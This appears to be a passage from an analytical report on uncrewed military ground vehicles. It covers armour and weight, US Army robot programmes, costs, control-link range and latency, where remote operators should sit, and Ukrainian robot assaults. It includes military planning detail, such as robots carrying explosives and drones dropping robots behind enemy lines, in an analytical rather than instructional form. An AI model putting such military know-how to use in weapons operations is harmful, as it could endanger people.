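A designer can also put thinner armour around electronics than around people. At 100 kilograms per square metre, the separate box would need only 0.4 tonnes of armour. But the less willing the army is to lose the vehicle, the more armour it will put back.

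### Hatches, air and shock

A crew needs more than armour. Army Futures Command's *Updated Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (OMFV) Characteristics* (2020), written for the US Army's replacement of its Bradley infantry carrier, required protection for soldiers against blasts under the hull, grenades, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. To protect its crew from poison gas, a vehicle needs filters, seals and a fan that keeps the pressure inside higher than outside, but a robot needs none of this equipment.

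A vehicle without a crew doesn't need hatches for people. Each hatch is a hole in the armour with its own hinges, locks and seals. A crew must be able to reach at least one hatch when the vehicle is on its side or on fire, so the designer has to keep the path to it clear of equipment. Mechanics still need access panels on an uncrewed vehicle, but they can open these slowly, from outside, with tools.

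Carrying a crew also limits how much shock and heat a vehicle can allow inside. The electronics in a guided artillery shell survive more than 10,000 g when the gun fires, whereas a few tens of g can break a seated person's spine. A mine can therefore kill a crew without breaking through the floor, while a robot with well-mounted electronics might drive away from the same explosion. The advantage of having no crew is less clear for heat. Military electronics can work at temperatures that would soon make a soldier collapse, but the fast computers that steer a vehicle produce a lot of heat and may need their own cooling.

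### Smaller crews and empty turrets

Some new vehicles carry fewer people without removing everyone. The M1E3, the planned next version of the American Abrams tank, has an uncrewed turret and a crew of three instead of four. The Congressional Research Service lists it as 10 tons (about 9 tonnes) lighter than the present tank, with a hybrid engine that is 50% more fuel efficient. An uncrewed turret can be smaller because its armour only has to cover the gun, ammunition and loading machinery. It is unclear how much of the weight saving comes from the turret and how much from the engine and other changes.

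Removing the first crew member from a vehicle usually saves less than removing the last. Shortening the crew space in the illustration by a quarter reduces its volume by 25% but its surface area by only 19%, because the end walls stay the same size. This saves 1.6 tonnes of armour. The vehicle still needs air filters, an escape hatch, a mine-resistant floor and limits on heat as long as anyone is on board.

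The Army earlier planned to replace the Bradley with the Ground Combat Vehicle, which was to carry a full squad of nine infantry soldiers instead of the Bradley's six, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Cancel the Army's Ground Combat Vehicle Program* (2013). The office's *Technical Challenges of the U.S. Army’s Ground Combat Vehicle Program* (2012) put the new vehicle at twice the Bradley's weight. One company's design weighed 64 to 70 tons and another's 70 to 84, depending on the armour package, Breaking Defense reported, so the infantry carrier could have weighed more than a tank.

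The Army also wanted better protection, so the three extra seats explain only part of this. But the effects of the two demands on weight multiply. If the protected surface grows by 30% and each square metre of armour becomes 50% heavier, the armour weighs almost twice as much. The Army later cancelled the programme.

### Crewed and uncrewed designs compared

In 2019 the US Army planned three sizes of Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. The table gives their weights and weapons as listed by the Congressional Research Service. Details of the medium robot's cannon come from *Army RFI* (2019), published by DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, and the weight of the Abrams comes from Breaking Defense.

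| Vehicle | People aboard | Weight in US tons | Main weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 Abrams tank | 4 | 60–75.5 | 105 or 120 mm gun |
| M2 Bradley infantry carrier | 9 | About 35 | 25 mm cannon |
| Heavy RCV (planned) | 0 | 20–30 | Gun able to defeat any known armoured vehicle |
| Medium RCV (planned) | 0 | 10–20 | 20–50 mm cannon |
| Light RCV (planned) | 0 | Up to 10 | Anti-tank missiles or recoilless weapons |

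The medium robot was to have a cannon comparable to the Bradley's but weigh perhaps half as much as the Bradley. Removing the three-person crew accounts for only part of that difference. The robot also carries no infantry, and the Army was willing to give it less protection.

The heavy robot would have been a better test, because the Army wanted it to be as survivable as a crewed vehicle. At 20 to 30 tons, it would have weighed less than half as much as most versions of the Abrams, though it could have been about as wide, at up to 3.7 metres. But these were planned limits, which Army vehicles often exceed. When the Army stopped production of the M10 Booker in 2025, Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said the Army had wanted a small, agile tank and got a heavy one, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*.

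The savings in weight are much clearer than those in price. The Ripsaw M3, which won the last RCV competition, weighs 8 tons, according to Small Wars Journal, and an Army source put the cost of the RCV at almost $3 million each. A crewed Abrams costs $6 million, according to Keller's *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are...* (2021). On those figures, the robot costs half as much as the tank but weighs about an eighth as much, so it costs roughly four times as much per ton. These prices depend heavily on how many vehicles an army buys and which parts it counts, but leaving out steel and crew seats clearly doesn't by itself make a combat vehicle cheap.

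Many current robots are also converted crewed vehicles, so they miss much of the possible weight saving. The US Marine Corps' ROGUE Fires is a modified Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armoured truck, that carries two anti-ship missiles where the crew and passengers would be. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Experience Prompts Pentagon to Expand UGV Use* (2026) reports that the Marines allocated about $92 million to it in 2026, out of more than $115 million that the Pentagon put into ground robots. IBEX, a supply robot that the Marines and the 75th Ranger Regiment plan to buy, uses the frame of a light off-road vehicle, the Polaris MRZR. A converted vehicle is larger than it needs to be, but its engine and axles are already in production and mechanics know how to repair them.

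### The optionally crewed compromise

An optionally crewed vehicle saves almost none of this weight because it must still be able to protect people. In the illustration, it keeps all 8.3 tonnes of crew armour. The electronics can sit behind the same armour, but the vehicle still needs a robot's cameras, computers and radios, so it probably weighs slightly more than an ordinary crewed vehicle.

The US Army chose this arrangement for its next attempt to replace the Bradley. Roque reports in *US Army deems 'survivability' against Russian weapons number one* that an earlier round had struggled to combine protection with transport by air. In the new round, the Army ranked survivability first and transportability seventh. In its 2020 list, Army Futures Command wrote that the vehicle "shall" protect its soldiers and "should" let commanders choose between a crew and remote operation. In such requirements,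 "shall" normally marks an obligation and "should" a wish that a designer can trade away.

The vehicle was also hard to shrink because its main job was to carry infantry. A platoon of these vehicles had to carry 30 soldiers, with a crew of at most two each. If a platoon had five vehicles, the crews would make up only 10 of the 40 people on board. Remote operation would remove those 10, but the other 30 would still need seats, armour and a way out.

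It was also unclear what the Army would use the uncrewed option for. Shephard Media's *Jury still out on role of optionally manned Bradley replacement* reported that the Army was still running simulations to find out which missions the vehicle could do without a crew. In June 2023 the Army renamed it the XM30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle, dropping "optionally manned" from the name. AFCEA's *Army Awards Contracts for Partially Autonomous Tactical Vehicle* reports that officials did not intend it to be fully autonomous. Electronic controls would let soldiers drive and shoot "by wire", and the vehicle would move by itself between waypoints. The Army would develop the software separately and could add more autonomy once it was mature.

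The option remains in this reduced form. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* (2026), updated in October, still describes a vehicle that soldiers can control remotely with no crew inside. In February 2026 Army leaders reportedly declined to approve the vehicle's next phase of development, to leave room for a major redesign. Two companies delivered their first prototypes around the start of September, and the Army expects to choose between them by June 2027.

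The Army has requested $547 million for 19 prototypes, or nearly $29 million each. Prototypes cost far more than production vehicles, so this figure is a poor guide to the final price. Still, a commander may hesitate to send such an expensive vehicle alone into a place that is too dangerous for its crew.

The best argument for the compromise is that some missions are more dangerous than others. If a tenth of a vehicle's missions account for half of its crew's deaths, sending it uncrewed on just those missions would halve the deaths. A crew could also climb in and drive the vehicle home if the control link failed. An army that wants these benefits has to accept the extra weight, and should not expect a smaller or cheaper vehicle.

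### What comes back

Replacing the crew with sensors cancels some of the savings. A crew member can look through a periscope, listen for a change in the engine or look out of the hatch, but a robot needs sensors to do the same. Cameras and lidar have to sit outside the armour to see, so small fragments that would not hurt a crew inside can blind them. The sensors also use power, which matters for a battery-driven robot that has to keep watch for days with its motor off.

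An army also has to buy more than the robot. An Army request to industry, *Robotic Combat Vehicle (Light) Full System Prototypes Platform*, defines the system as a control station, a radio, the vehicle, its payloads and the software. If the operators sit in another armoured vehicle, they need a protected space there. In the illustration, a robot and a separate crew space of the original size together need 9.9 tonnes of armour, more than the crewed vehicle did. The army therefore saves armour only if one crew space serves several robots.

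A crew also spends much of its time looking after the vehicle. Soldiers check the oil, tighten the tracks, replace worn track pads, clean the gun, refuel, load ammunition and hang camouflage nets. If three crew members each spend two hours a day on this, four vehicles need 24 hours of work a day. Replacing the vehicles with robots removes the twelve crew members but leaves most of the work, enough to occupy two mechanics for ten hours a day. Similarly, when a tank's crew shrinks from four people to three, each has a third more maintenance and guard duty to do.

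Moving this work to the rear is a gain, because a mechanic in a workshop ten kilometres back is much safer than a tank crew. But some faults happen in places where it is dangerous to send people. A jammed machine gun that a gunner inside the vehicle might clear in half a minute can end a robot's mission. A thrown track or a shallow ditch can strand a robot until another machine or a recovery team reaches it.

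Ukrainian experience suggests that even a simple robot needs a lot of support. In the summer of 2025, a Droid TW 12.7, a small robot with a heavy machine gun, defended an intersection for 45 days while drones overhead found targets for its remote operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). A Ukrainian army spokesperson said there was never enough battery life or ammunition. Infantry holding the same ground would also have needed supplies, but they could have carried and loaded the ammunition themselves. Farr (2026), in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, advises armies to buy communications and repair capacity before armed robots. That is sensible, since a robot that nobody can recharge or repair is soon lost even without enemy fire.

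### When a robot costs too much to lose

The Army classed its light RCV as "expendable", meaning it expected and accepted that the vehicle would be destroyed in combat. It called the medium version "durable" and the heavy one "nonexpendable". Early on, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress ask whether the expendable robots would cost less than the crewed vehicles they would replace or supplement.

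Roque's *Pentagon budget 2022* reports that the Army announced in January 2020 that it would buy four light uncrewed prototypes from QinetiQ and four medium ones from Textron, and that it asked Congress for $84.5 million for development in fiscal year 2022. The Army postponed the medium version in 2023 and then merged the designs into a single vehicle. Industry sources said in March 2025 that Textron's Ripsaw M3 had won the competition, but the Army never signed the contract. In May a general told staff that development would stop.

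An Army source told Breaking Defense that the service did not want to choose one supplier "and pay almost $3 million per copy". *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*, from the defence conference organiser IDGA, also blames the programme's complexity. Army officials had admitted in 2024 that the off-road driving software was another weakness, so the price was probably not the only reason.

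Three months later the Army asked industry for a replacement costing less than $650,000. According to Breaking Defense's *Army moving out with cheaper Robotic Combat Vehicle competition* (2025), the Army wanted a payload of more than 2,200 pounds, a speed of at least 25 miles an hour off road, a range of at least 140 miles, and cameras, thermal sensors and microphones covering every direction. Soldiers would be able to drive the vehicle remotely, and its software would let it follow waypoints or another vehicle. Weapons and electronic-warfare equipment count as payloads, so an armed version would probably cost more. The $650,000 is a ceiling in a request for information, and no company had yet shown that it could build the vehicle for that price.

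Ukraine pays far less for its ground robots. Small Wars Journal puts the cost of the robot at the intersection at between $10,000 and $30,000. SOFX's *Army's New Robotics Hub Seeks Dual-Role UGV for Resupply and Casualty Evacuation* reports that Ukraine contracted 25,000 ground robots for the first half of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. That order would cost $500 million at an assumed average of $20,000 per robot, and more than $16 billion at $650,000 per robot.

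Because the robots are cheap, commanders can accept losses that would otherwise seem absurd. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. The enemy destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64-kilometre journey. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, another robot spent 12 hours retrieving a casualty over a route that commanders considered too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. A drone hit the robot, which briefly lost communications, but the wounded soldier survived.

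The table below compares three prices. Its last column is for a commander deciding whether to send people to recover a robot that has broken down within reach of the enemy. Recovery is worthwhile only if the chance of losing one soldier is lower than the figure in that column. This assumes that preventing one death is worth about $13 million, the value American transport officials use when they judge road safety projects.

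| Price of one robot | Robots that $65 million buys | Cost of losing six | Risk of one death at which recovery stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 21 | $18 million | 23% |
| $650,000 | 100 | $3.9 million | 5% |
| $20,000 | 3,250 | $120,000 | 0.15% |

Armies don't use a road safety formula to make these decisions, and few commanders would accept a 23% risk of death to save a machine. But a unit that loses six of its 21 robots has lost more than a quarter of them, and it may not get replacements for months. It will be tempted to treat the remaining robots as too valuable to lose, either by risking soldiers to recover a stranded one or by holding them back from the dangerous work that justified buying them. Keller reports that a RAND war game with robotic combat vehicles raised the same worry.

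By that test, $20,000 is clearly low enough and $3 million probably isn't. The $650,000 robot is harder to judge. It may be cheap enough to lose while clearing a lane through a minefield in a major attack, but not on a daily run with water and batteries. The payload's price matters too. The two missiles on a ROGUE Fires vehicle cost roughly $2 million each, so a cheaper truck would not make the whole system expendable.

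The Ukrainian robots are cheap partly because they do less. The American requirement is for a vehicle that can keep up with an armoured brigade for 140 miles, whereas most Ukrainian robots cover the last few miles between a drop-off point and a trench. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat, according to Bidochko. These figures are strong evidence that an army can remove people from short supply runs at low cost, but they are much less informative about whether a cheap robot could replace a Bradley.

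A vehicle's price also affects how much it is worth having an operator who can take over the driving or stop the vehicle. If the vehicle costs $3 million, an operator who keeps it out of one ditch a month easily pays for the radio and the training. If it costs $20,000 and carries batteries, an army may do better to accept the software's driving mistakes and buy more robots. That reasoning doesn't extend to weapons or to robots carrying wounded soldiers. A wrongful shot is just as deadly from a $20,000 robot as from a tank, so a low price is no reason to remove the human check on firing.

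## Placing the operator near the vehicle but outside it

An operator outside the vehicle could sit 200 metres away or on another continent. Nitu recommends a few kilometres, close enough to reach a broken-down vehicle and far enough to survive its destruction. Nearby operators also have a shorter control link and can climb into the vehicle if that link fails. But a mechanic can be near the vehicle without the operator, and some Ukrainian commanders now want to separate the two jobs.

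### One carrier, four vehicles

In Nitu's plan, the operators ride in an armoured personnel carrier, which normally takes infantry into battle. Computer workstations and radios replace the passenger seats. The carrier has to cross the same ground and travel as far as the fighting vehicles, but it can be simpler and more lightly armed, so an army could convert one it already owns. It follows the fighting vehicles at a distance that depends mostly on the range of the enemy's direct-fire weapons, such as tank guns.

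Nitu assumes that each carrier holds two crews and that each crew operates two vehicles. If a crew has three people, as in Nitu's fully crewed design, six operators and a driver can run four vehicles that would otherwise need twelve soldiers. A carrier three kilometres back, travelling at 20 kilometres an hour, can reach a stranded vehicle in nine minutes. Operators in another country would need a separate recovery team, which Nitu expects to arrive within hours. That team would face some of the risk that the operators had avoided.

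If the control link fails, a crew can board its vehicle and drive it from inside, but two crews can board only two of the four vehicles. Against an enemy who jams persistently, Nitu would therefore give each crew one vehicle. Four vehicles then need two carriers and 14 people, two more than if the crews had stayed aboard. The plan needs fewer people only when the links are reliable enough for each crew to run several vehicles, which is when the ability to board matters least.

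Boarding also requires the crew space that an uncrewed design removes. At the 8.3 tonnes of armour per crew space in the earlier illustration, four vehicles would carry 33 tonnes in total to protect seats that are usually empty. The crew would also have to leave the carrier and cross open ground to reach a vehicle that may have stopped because the enemy hit it. A cheaper alternative is a socket on the hull for a hand controller, which would let a soldier drive the vehicle while walking beside it. The soldier could recover a vehicle with a broken radio this way, but could not fight from it.

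Putting both crews in one carrier concentrates the risk. If each fighting vehicle has a probability p of being destroyed, the carrier has a probability c, and the same share of occupants die when any vehicle is destroyed, then expected deaths are proportional to 12p with crews aboard and 7c with operators in the carrier. The carrier is safer as long as c is less than about 1.7 times p. A carrier behind the front should easily meet that condition against tanks. It may not meet it against drones, because an enemy who recognises the carrier can disable four vehicles by destroying one.

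### Radio, cable and satellite

Radios that carry video usually need a fairly clear line between their antennas. Over perfectly smooth ground, the curve of the Earth limits their range to about

d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and the antenna heights, h₁ and h₂, are in metres. A robot with an antenna 1.5 metres above the ground and a carrier with one at 3 metres could be 12 kilometres apart. A 10-metre mast on the carrier increases this to 18 kilometres, and a drone carrying a relay at 100 metres could reach the robot from 46.

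Radio range is much shorter over real ground. With antennas this low, a rise of a few metres, a wood or a village can block the signal. The ground also reflects radio waves, and the reflection partly cancels the direct signal. Beyond a few hundred metres, doubling the distance can cut the received power to a sixteenth, compared with a quarter in open space. *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026), from the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal, reports that hills and vegetation in Ukraine make radio communication harder for ground robots than for aerial drones. An operator a few kilometres away may therefore need a relay, as a distant one does.

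Each relay is another thing that can fail. If a signal has to pass through three links, and each works 97% of the time independently of the others, the whole chain works about 91% of the time.

A fibre-optic cable avoids the line-of-sight problem and carries plenty of video. The robot unwinds the cable from a spool as it drives, so it doesn't drag the whole length behind it. But the length of cable on the spool limits how far the robot can go, and another vehicle can cut the cable by driving over it.

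With a satellite link, the robot needs a view of the sky but no line of sight to its operator. The operator can then be almost anywhere, though the delay depends heavily on the type of satellite.

### How delay affects driving

Latency is the delay between an event at the vehicle and the operator's response taking effect there. It includes signal travel time, equipment delay and the operator's reaction time. The table uses assumed values of 0.2 seconds for the camera, video compression, screen and vehicle controls, and one second for an operator to react to something unexpected.

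| Link | Signal travel, both ways | Total latency | Distance covered at 10 km/h | Distance covered at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio over 5 km, or fibre over 20 km | Under 0.001 s | 1.20 s | 3.3 m | 16 m |
| Low-orbit satellites | About 0.05 s | 1.25 s | 3.5 m | 17 m |
| Geostationary satellite | 0.48 s | 1.68 s | 4.7 m | 23 m |
| Two geostationary satellites in turn | 0.95 s | 2.15 s | 6.0 m | 29 m |

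A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the equator, about 36,000 kilometres up. The vehicle's picture has to travel up to the satellite and down to the operator, and the operator's command has to make the same trip back. Even at the speed of light, the two trips together take nearly half a second. Low-orbit satellites, such as Starlink's, are only a few hundred kilometres up.

In an emergency stop, the operator's reaction time is the largest part of the delay, whichever link the army uses. Link delay affects steering more because steering requires constant small corrections. If the vehicle drifts left, the operator steers right, sees no change for half a second, and steers further right. By the time the video shows the first correction, the vehicle has turned too far and needs another.

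Laboratory studies have found that even short delays worsen performance. In 1993 Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware asked people to point at targets on a screen. When the lag rose from about 8 to 225 milliseconds, the task took 64% longer and errors more than tripled. A 2007 review of remote driving by Jessie Chen and colleagues cites a simulator study in which a delay of 170 milliseconds made driving worse. Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell observed in 1963 that people using mechanical arms with much longer delays would make a short movement, wait to see its result, and then make another. A driver who moved for two seconds and then waited for two would average half the speed of one who drove continuously.

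The 200 milliseconds assumed for the equipment is already above 170 milliseconds, so even an operator next to the vehicle would have some trouble. A faster camera and screen could help as much as moving the operator closer. Cable length adds little delay, since light takes about 2.5 milliseconds to travel through 500 kilometres of fibre.

In 2019, when few armies could get a low-orbit satellite link, Nitu compared nearby operators with distant ones who depended on satellites. The latency argument for staying close is weaker now. It is weaker still for vehicles that drive themselves, because an operator who sets waypoints or vetoes a route can usually tolerate an extra half-second of delay. It remains strong for fast teleoperation where an army has only geostationary satellites.

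### Operators within range of drones

A few kilometres was once a reasonable distance from danger because it put operators behind cover and near the edge of a tank gun's useful range, but small attack drones fly much further. Soldiers in Ukraine use the term "kill zone" for the area where drones can find and hit almost anything that moves. UNN's *In October, our aerial unmanned systems hit 77,000 enemy targets* (2025) links to a report that puts the zone at 20 kilometres, and an interviewer for the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua put it at 25 in December 2025.

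Those figures could be the zone's total width or its depth on each side of the front. If they are the total width, the zone extends 10 to 12 kilometres on each side, which is roughly the range of the low antennas over perfectly smooth ground. If the zone is 20 kilometres deep on each side, operators relying on direct radio have to work inside it. In either case, Nitu's carrier would be well within reach of drones.

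A carrier is also harder to hide than a few people in a cellar. It is large and warm, leaves tracks, and transmits whenever its crews send a command. Operators in a dugout can place their antenna some distance away and connect it by cable, so that a strike on the antenna doesn't kill them. But they can't stay in a dugout and keep up with armoured forces that advance 30 kilometres in a day. Those forces would need operators who move with them, or links that work over long distances.

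### RAND's wargame and the reply to it

In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when robots depend on a nearby control vehicle. They adapted a commercial tabletop game in which an American company fought a Russian one. Participants played it once with remotely operated robots and once with fully autonomous ones.

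*Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare* (Wallace and Mills, 2021) describes the rules in more detail. Both games were set in the Baltic states in the 2030s, where American infantry with light and medium robots and aerial drones attacked a Russian company in a concealed position. In the remote-control game, players could direct a robot only while its control vehicle had a direct line of sight to it and the enemy was not jamming. Each control vehicle could run at most two robots, so the Americans could not mass robots against a single position. In the other game, the robots manoeuvred, identified targets and fired without human help, and they always did what the players wanted.

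The remotely operated robots did badly, and Tarraf and colleagues concluded that they had "distinct disadvantages that were easily exploitable" compared with both autonomous robots and crewed vehicles. Players used robots as armed scouts and often as bait. The journalist David Axe concluded in Forbes that an army should choose either people or self-driving robots and be wary of anything in between.

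Wallace and Mills, who both worked on the US Army's ground robots, replied that the result was almost guaranteed because one side of the comparison had perfect software. They argue against waiting mainly because armies learn through practice. American troops used night-vision equipment in Vietnam but did not master fighting in the dark until the 1980s and 1990s, and Wallace and Mills expect robots to take similar practice. Soldiers who use robots in realistic training also produce the data that engineers need to improve the software. And since nobody agrees on what full autonomy is, an army that waits for it cannot know when to stop waiting. Meanwhile, soldiers would still have to breach obstacles under fire and investigate possible chemical attacks themselves.

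This is a good answer to Axe, though it came from people with a stake in the programme. Ukraine's heavy use of remotely driven robots since then also supports it. But it does not refute the wargame's narrower finding that robots are easy to exploit if they have to stay in view of a control vehicle that can handle only two of them. The size of this disadvantage is unknown because each set of rules was played only once. The cause is plausible, and an army can reduce the disadvantage with relays, satellites or software that needs less attention.

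### American control vehicles

The limit of two robots matched the Army's equipment at the time. In August 2019, at Camp Grayling, Michigan, the Army demonstrated a crewed vehicle whose soldiers could operate two robots, aided by video from an aerial drone. *Army demos prototype manned fighting vehicle teamed with robotic combat vehicle platoon* (Aliotta, 2019) reports that the Army then sent two of these control vehicles and four stand-in robots for safety tests before giving them to soldiers.

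A cavalry platoon from Texas tried the same ratio in July 2024, with two control vehicles running four robots on reconnaissance and security missions. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) reports that the soldiers found they needed a third control vehicle to operate effectively and to use different radio networks. Besides driving the robots, they had to learn to talk to one another while reporting to their company commander. In September they went to the National Training Center with three control vehicles for the same four robots.

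An Army colonel told Lacdan that some units still needed two soldiers for each robot. At that rate, four robots need eight operators. If each of the three control vehicles also has a driver and a commander, the total is 14 people. That is twice as many as in Nitu's plan and more than the 12 who would crew four of Nitu's vehicles from inside. The trial therefore supports the idea that soldiers can fight from outside the vehicle, but it doesn't show that this requires fewer soldiers.

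Better driving software has improved the ratio since then. In DARPA's October 2026 test at Fort Knox, one operator directed four self-driving vehicles. That was a short demonstration, probably with engineers standing by, whereas the cavalry platoon had to operate throughout a long exercise. Still, the difference suggests that the 2024 platoon needed so many people because it had to drive its robots, and that being nearby did little to reduce the work.

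### Where Ukrainian operators sit

Ukraine has far more experience of remote operation than any test programme. NC13, a unit of the 3rd Assault Brigade that fights only with armed ground robots, has operated them from dugouts. In the dev.ua interview *50% of our unit’s fighters are former SZChshnyky*, NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said that the unit had invited manufacturers to try controlling their robots from a dugout, and that many improved their equipment afterwards.

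Zinkevych also supports moving operators out of range altogether, into cities. The commander of the Achilles unit had announced that the unit would try in 2026 to move its drone operators to the rear, perhaps as far as Kyiv, and leave engineers near the front. Zinkevych told dev.ua that this was already happening. Operators gain experience on every mission and take a long time to replace, so an army shouldn't lose them to a drone if they can do the same work elsewhere.

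Nitu wants the crew nearby largely so that it can free or repair the vehicle, but an engineer can do that without knowing how to aim its gun. Separating repair from gunnery leaves fewer people in danger, although the engineers who stay may resent being the only ones there.

Many Ukrainian ground robots carry a Starlink terminal, often with a digital radio as a second link, and some trail fibre-optic cable. A satellite terminal lets an operator in a city drive a robot at the front with little added delay. But it also gives the enemy one more thing to look for and makes the army dependent on the company that runs the satellites.

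Units disagree about how much driving to hand over to software. Zinkevych described NC13 as partly "autonomy haters". The unit accepts software that helps to aim or to watch a sector, but it doesn't want software driving an armed robot from one point to another. Zinkevych sees the robot as a replacement for a soldier's hands. An operator who works this way needs good video for the whole journey. The Lava Regiment's operator could manage with much less because the vehicle steered itself for most of its supply run.

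### How many missions, and how many people

Ukrainian forces logged just over 2,900 ground-robot missions in November 2025, according to *Defence Forces expand use of UGVs* (2026). *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), from Ukraine's state news agency Укрінформ, reports 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, about a thousand a day.

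Soldiers record these missions in DELTA, the army's battlefield information system, and staff at Brave1, a government defence-technology agency, verify them. The checks seem to have some effect, because *Robots at work* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) gave 25,143 missions for August and the ministry later lowered this to 25,136. Units earn points for verified missions and can exchange them for equipment, so part of the growth may come from better record-keeping. The totals also don't show how many robots came back. Even so, they are strong evidence that a person outside the vehicle can run short supply trips on a large scale.

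The number of people this saves is less clear. Zinkevych compares a robot armed with a heavy machine gun to the three or four soldiers who normally operate one. For supply, Zinkevych estimates that one battalion moves up to 1,000 kilograms a night. Carrying 800 kilograms of that by hand would take 40 soldiers at 20 kilograms each. Zinkevych describes this as saving the lives of 41 or 42 infantrymen a night, but most of them would presumably have survived the trip.

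The unit's figure of 6,000 "lives saved" has the same problem. In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026), Zinkevych explains that it counts people whom robots replaced on strike missions. For example, destroying a dugout and the infantry inside might take up to eight soldiers, and the unit sent two robots full of explosives instead. That is a large reduction in the number of people exposed, but not all of them would necessarily have died.

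Such comparisons also leave out the people who support the robot, such as the drone crews who found targets for the machine-gun robot that held an intersection for 45 days. A photograph by the German broadcaster DW shows two men loading a supply robot at night. Most of a gun crew's work has moved out of the trench, but some of it is now done by people still within range of drones.

Remote operation is unusually well suited to holding a position. The robot stays still most of the time, so latency matters only when the operator aims, and a relay or cable can stay in one place for weeks. DW describes a machine-gun robot that could stay on standby for long periods. An attacking robot needs a good link along its whole route, much of which the enemy can see.

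### Attacking with robots

Ground robots rarely attack. Tucha reports that NC13 carried out more than 60 assault and special operations and 103 sabotage missions in nine months. Ukraine's supply and evacuation robots now carry out more missions than that in an average day.

Some of the attacks have worked. In 2025 the soldiers who later formed NC13 captured enemy troops and a position using robots. In May 2026, according to 24 Kanal, the 100th Mechanised Brigade attacked with three robots, one of which drew the enemy's attention while another carried 300 kilograms of explosives to a shelter. 404 Media, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes an assault by the Khartiia brigade with ground robots and 50 aerial drones. The robots took the position, but the brigade then had to send soldiers to secure it.

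In the autumn offensive near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, attack robots operated where their operators could not stay nearby. Heavy drones dropped the robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Makes World-First Airborne Robot Assault Behind Russian Lines During Counteroffensive*. 24 Kanal reports that the robots then moved autonomously towards their targets. NC13, the unit that used this tactic, had opposed self-driving robots ten months earlier, so either it has changed its mind or "autonomously" loosely describes robots controlled from a long distance.

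The largest known robot assault became public on 6 November 2026. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, which relies on Russian Telegram channels, lists 28 robots from Ukraine's Third Army Corps. Two carried Mk 19 automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two AT4 anti-tank weapons each, and eight carried explosives to detonate at Russian positions. No Ukrainian infantry took part, according to 24 Kanal.

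According to 24 Kanal, the Russians said they had stopped the attack with large numbers of small attack drones and munitions dropped from the air. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that the Russian drones won, but expects this to matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Video of the battle leaves little doubt that it took place, but the exact count and the result come mainly from Russian accounts.

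The robots had limited firepower for their number. An AT4 fires only once, so the 18 robots carrying them had 36 shots in total, and they had to come within a few hundred metres to use them. At the $20,000 per robot assumed earlier, all 28 would cost $560,000 before weapons, less than the price ceiling for one of the robots the US Army wants. Losing them all would be a setback for the Third Army Corps, but its operators could try again the next week.

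None of these reports gives the operators' location or number, so the assault is weak evidence for placing operators at any particular distance from the vehicles. The assault also shows that placing operators outside the vehicles cannot make up for a lack of infantry. Zinkevych told dev.ua that technology might take over up to 80% of an infantryman's tasks, but that territory belongs to the side whose infantry is on it.

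### Nearby, aboard or far away

Whether an operator should be near the vehicle depends largely on the vehicle's cost. Suppose that a crew a few kilometres away can save one extra vehicle in every ten missions, by freeing it from mud or fixing a fault before the enemy finds it. If the vehicle is a $20,000 robot, the crew's presence saves an average of $2,000 a mission. If preventing a death is valued at $13 million, that saving justifies a risk of about one in 6,500 per mission that someone in the crew dies. For a $3 million vehicle, the saving is $300,000 a mission, which justifies a risk of about one in 43. An army should therefore rarely endanger operators to look after a cheap robot, unless it is carrying someone wounded.

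Operating a vehicle from nearby is clearly better than riding aboard when the job doesn't need people in the vehicle and the trip is short enough to keep a link. Examples include supply runs, mine clearing, static machine guns and the first approach to an enemy position. The benefit is smaller for an infantry carrier, because removing a crew of two still leaves the passengers at risk. A crew aboard is better when the vehicle has to keep fighting after it loses contact and the army doesn't want software to choose targets by itself.

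Nearby operators have the greatest advantage over those in a distant city during a fast advance by expensive vehicles. Their control vehicle can keep up with the advance, recovering a vehicle takes minutes, and they hear the same orders and warnings as the troops around them. Nearby operators are also useful when satellite links are unavailable or too slow for teleoperation. On a static front full of drones, operators with a working low-orbit link are better placed far away, and the army can keep only the people who load and repair the robots close to the front.

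Those people could also have their own limited override. A handheld transmitter with a range of 100 metres would let a soldier unloading a robot stop it before it reversed over someone, even if its operator in Kyiv had seen nothing wrong. The transmitter wouldn't need video, and the army could design it so that it cannot steer the robot or fire its weapon, which would limit the damage if the enemy captured it.

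## What happens when the override signal is jammed, cut or faked

An operator outside the vehicle can override it only while the control link works. When the link fails, the vehicle has to follow instructions written beforehand, and the right instruction depends on where the vehicle is and what it is doing. An enemy may also try to send false commands over the link.

### Noticing that the link has gone

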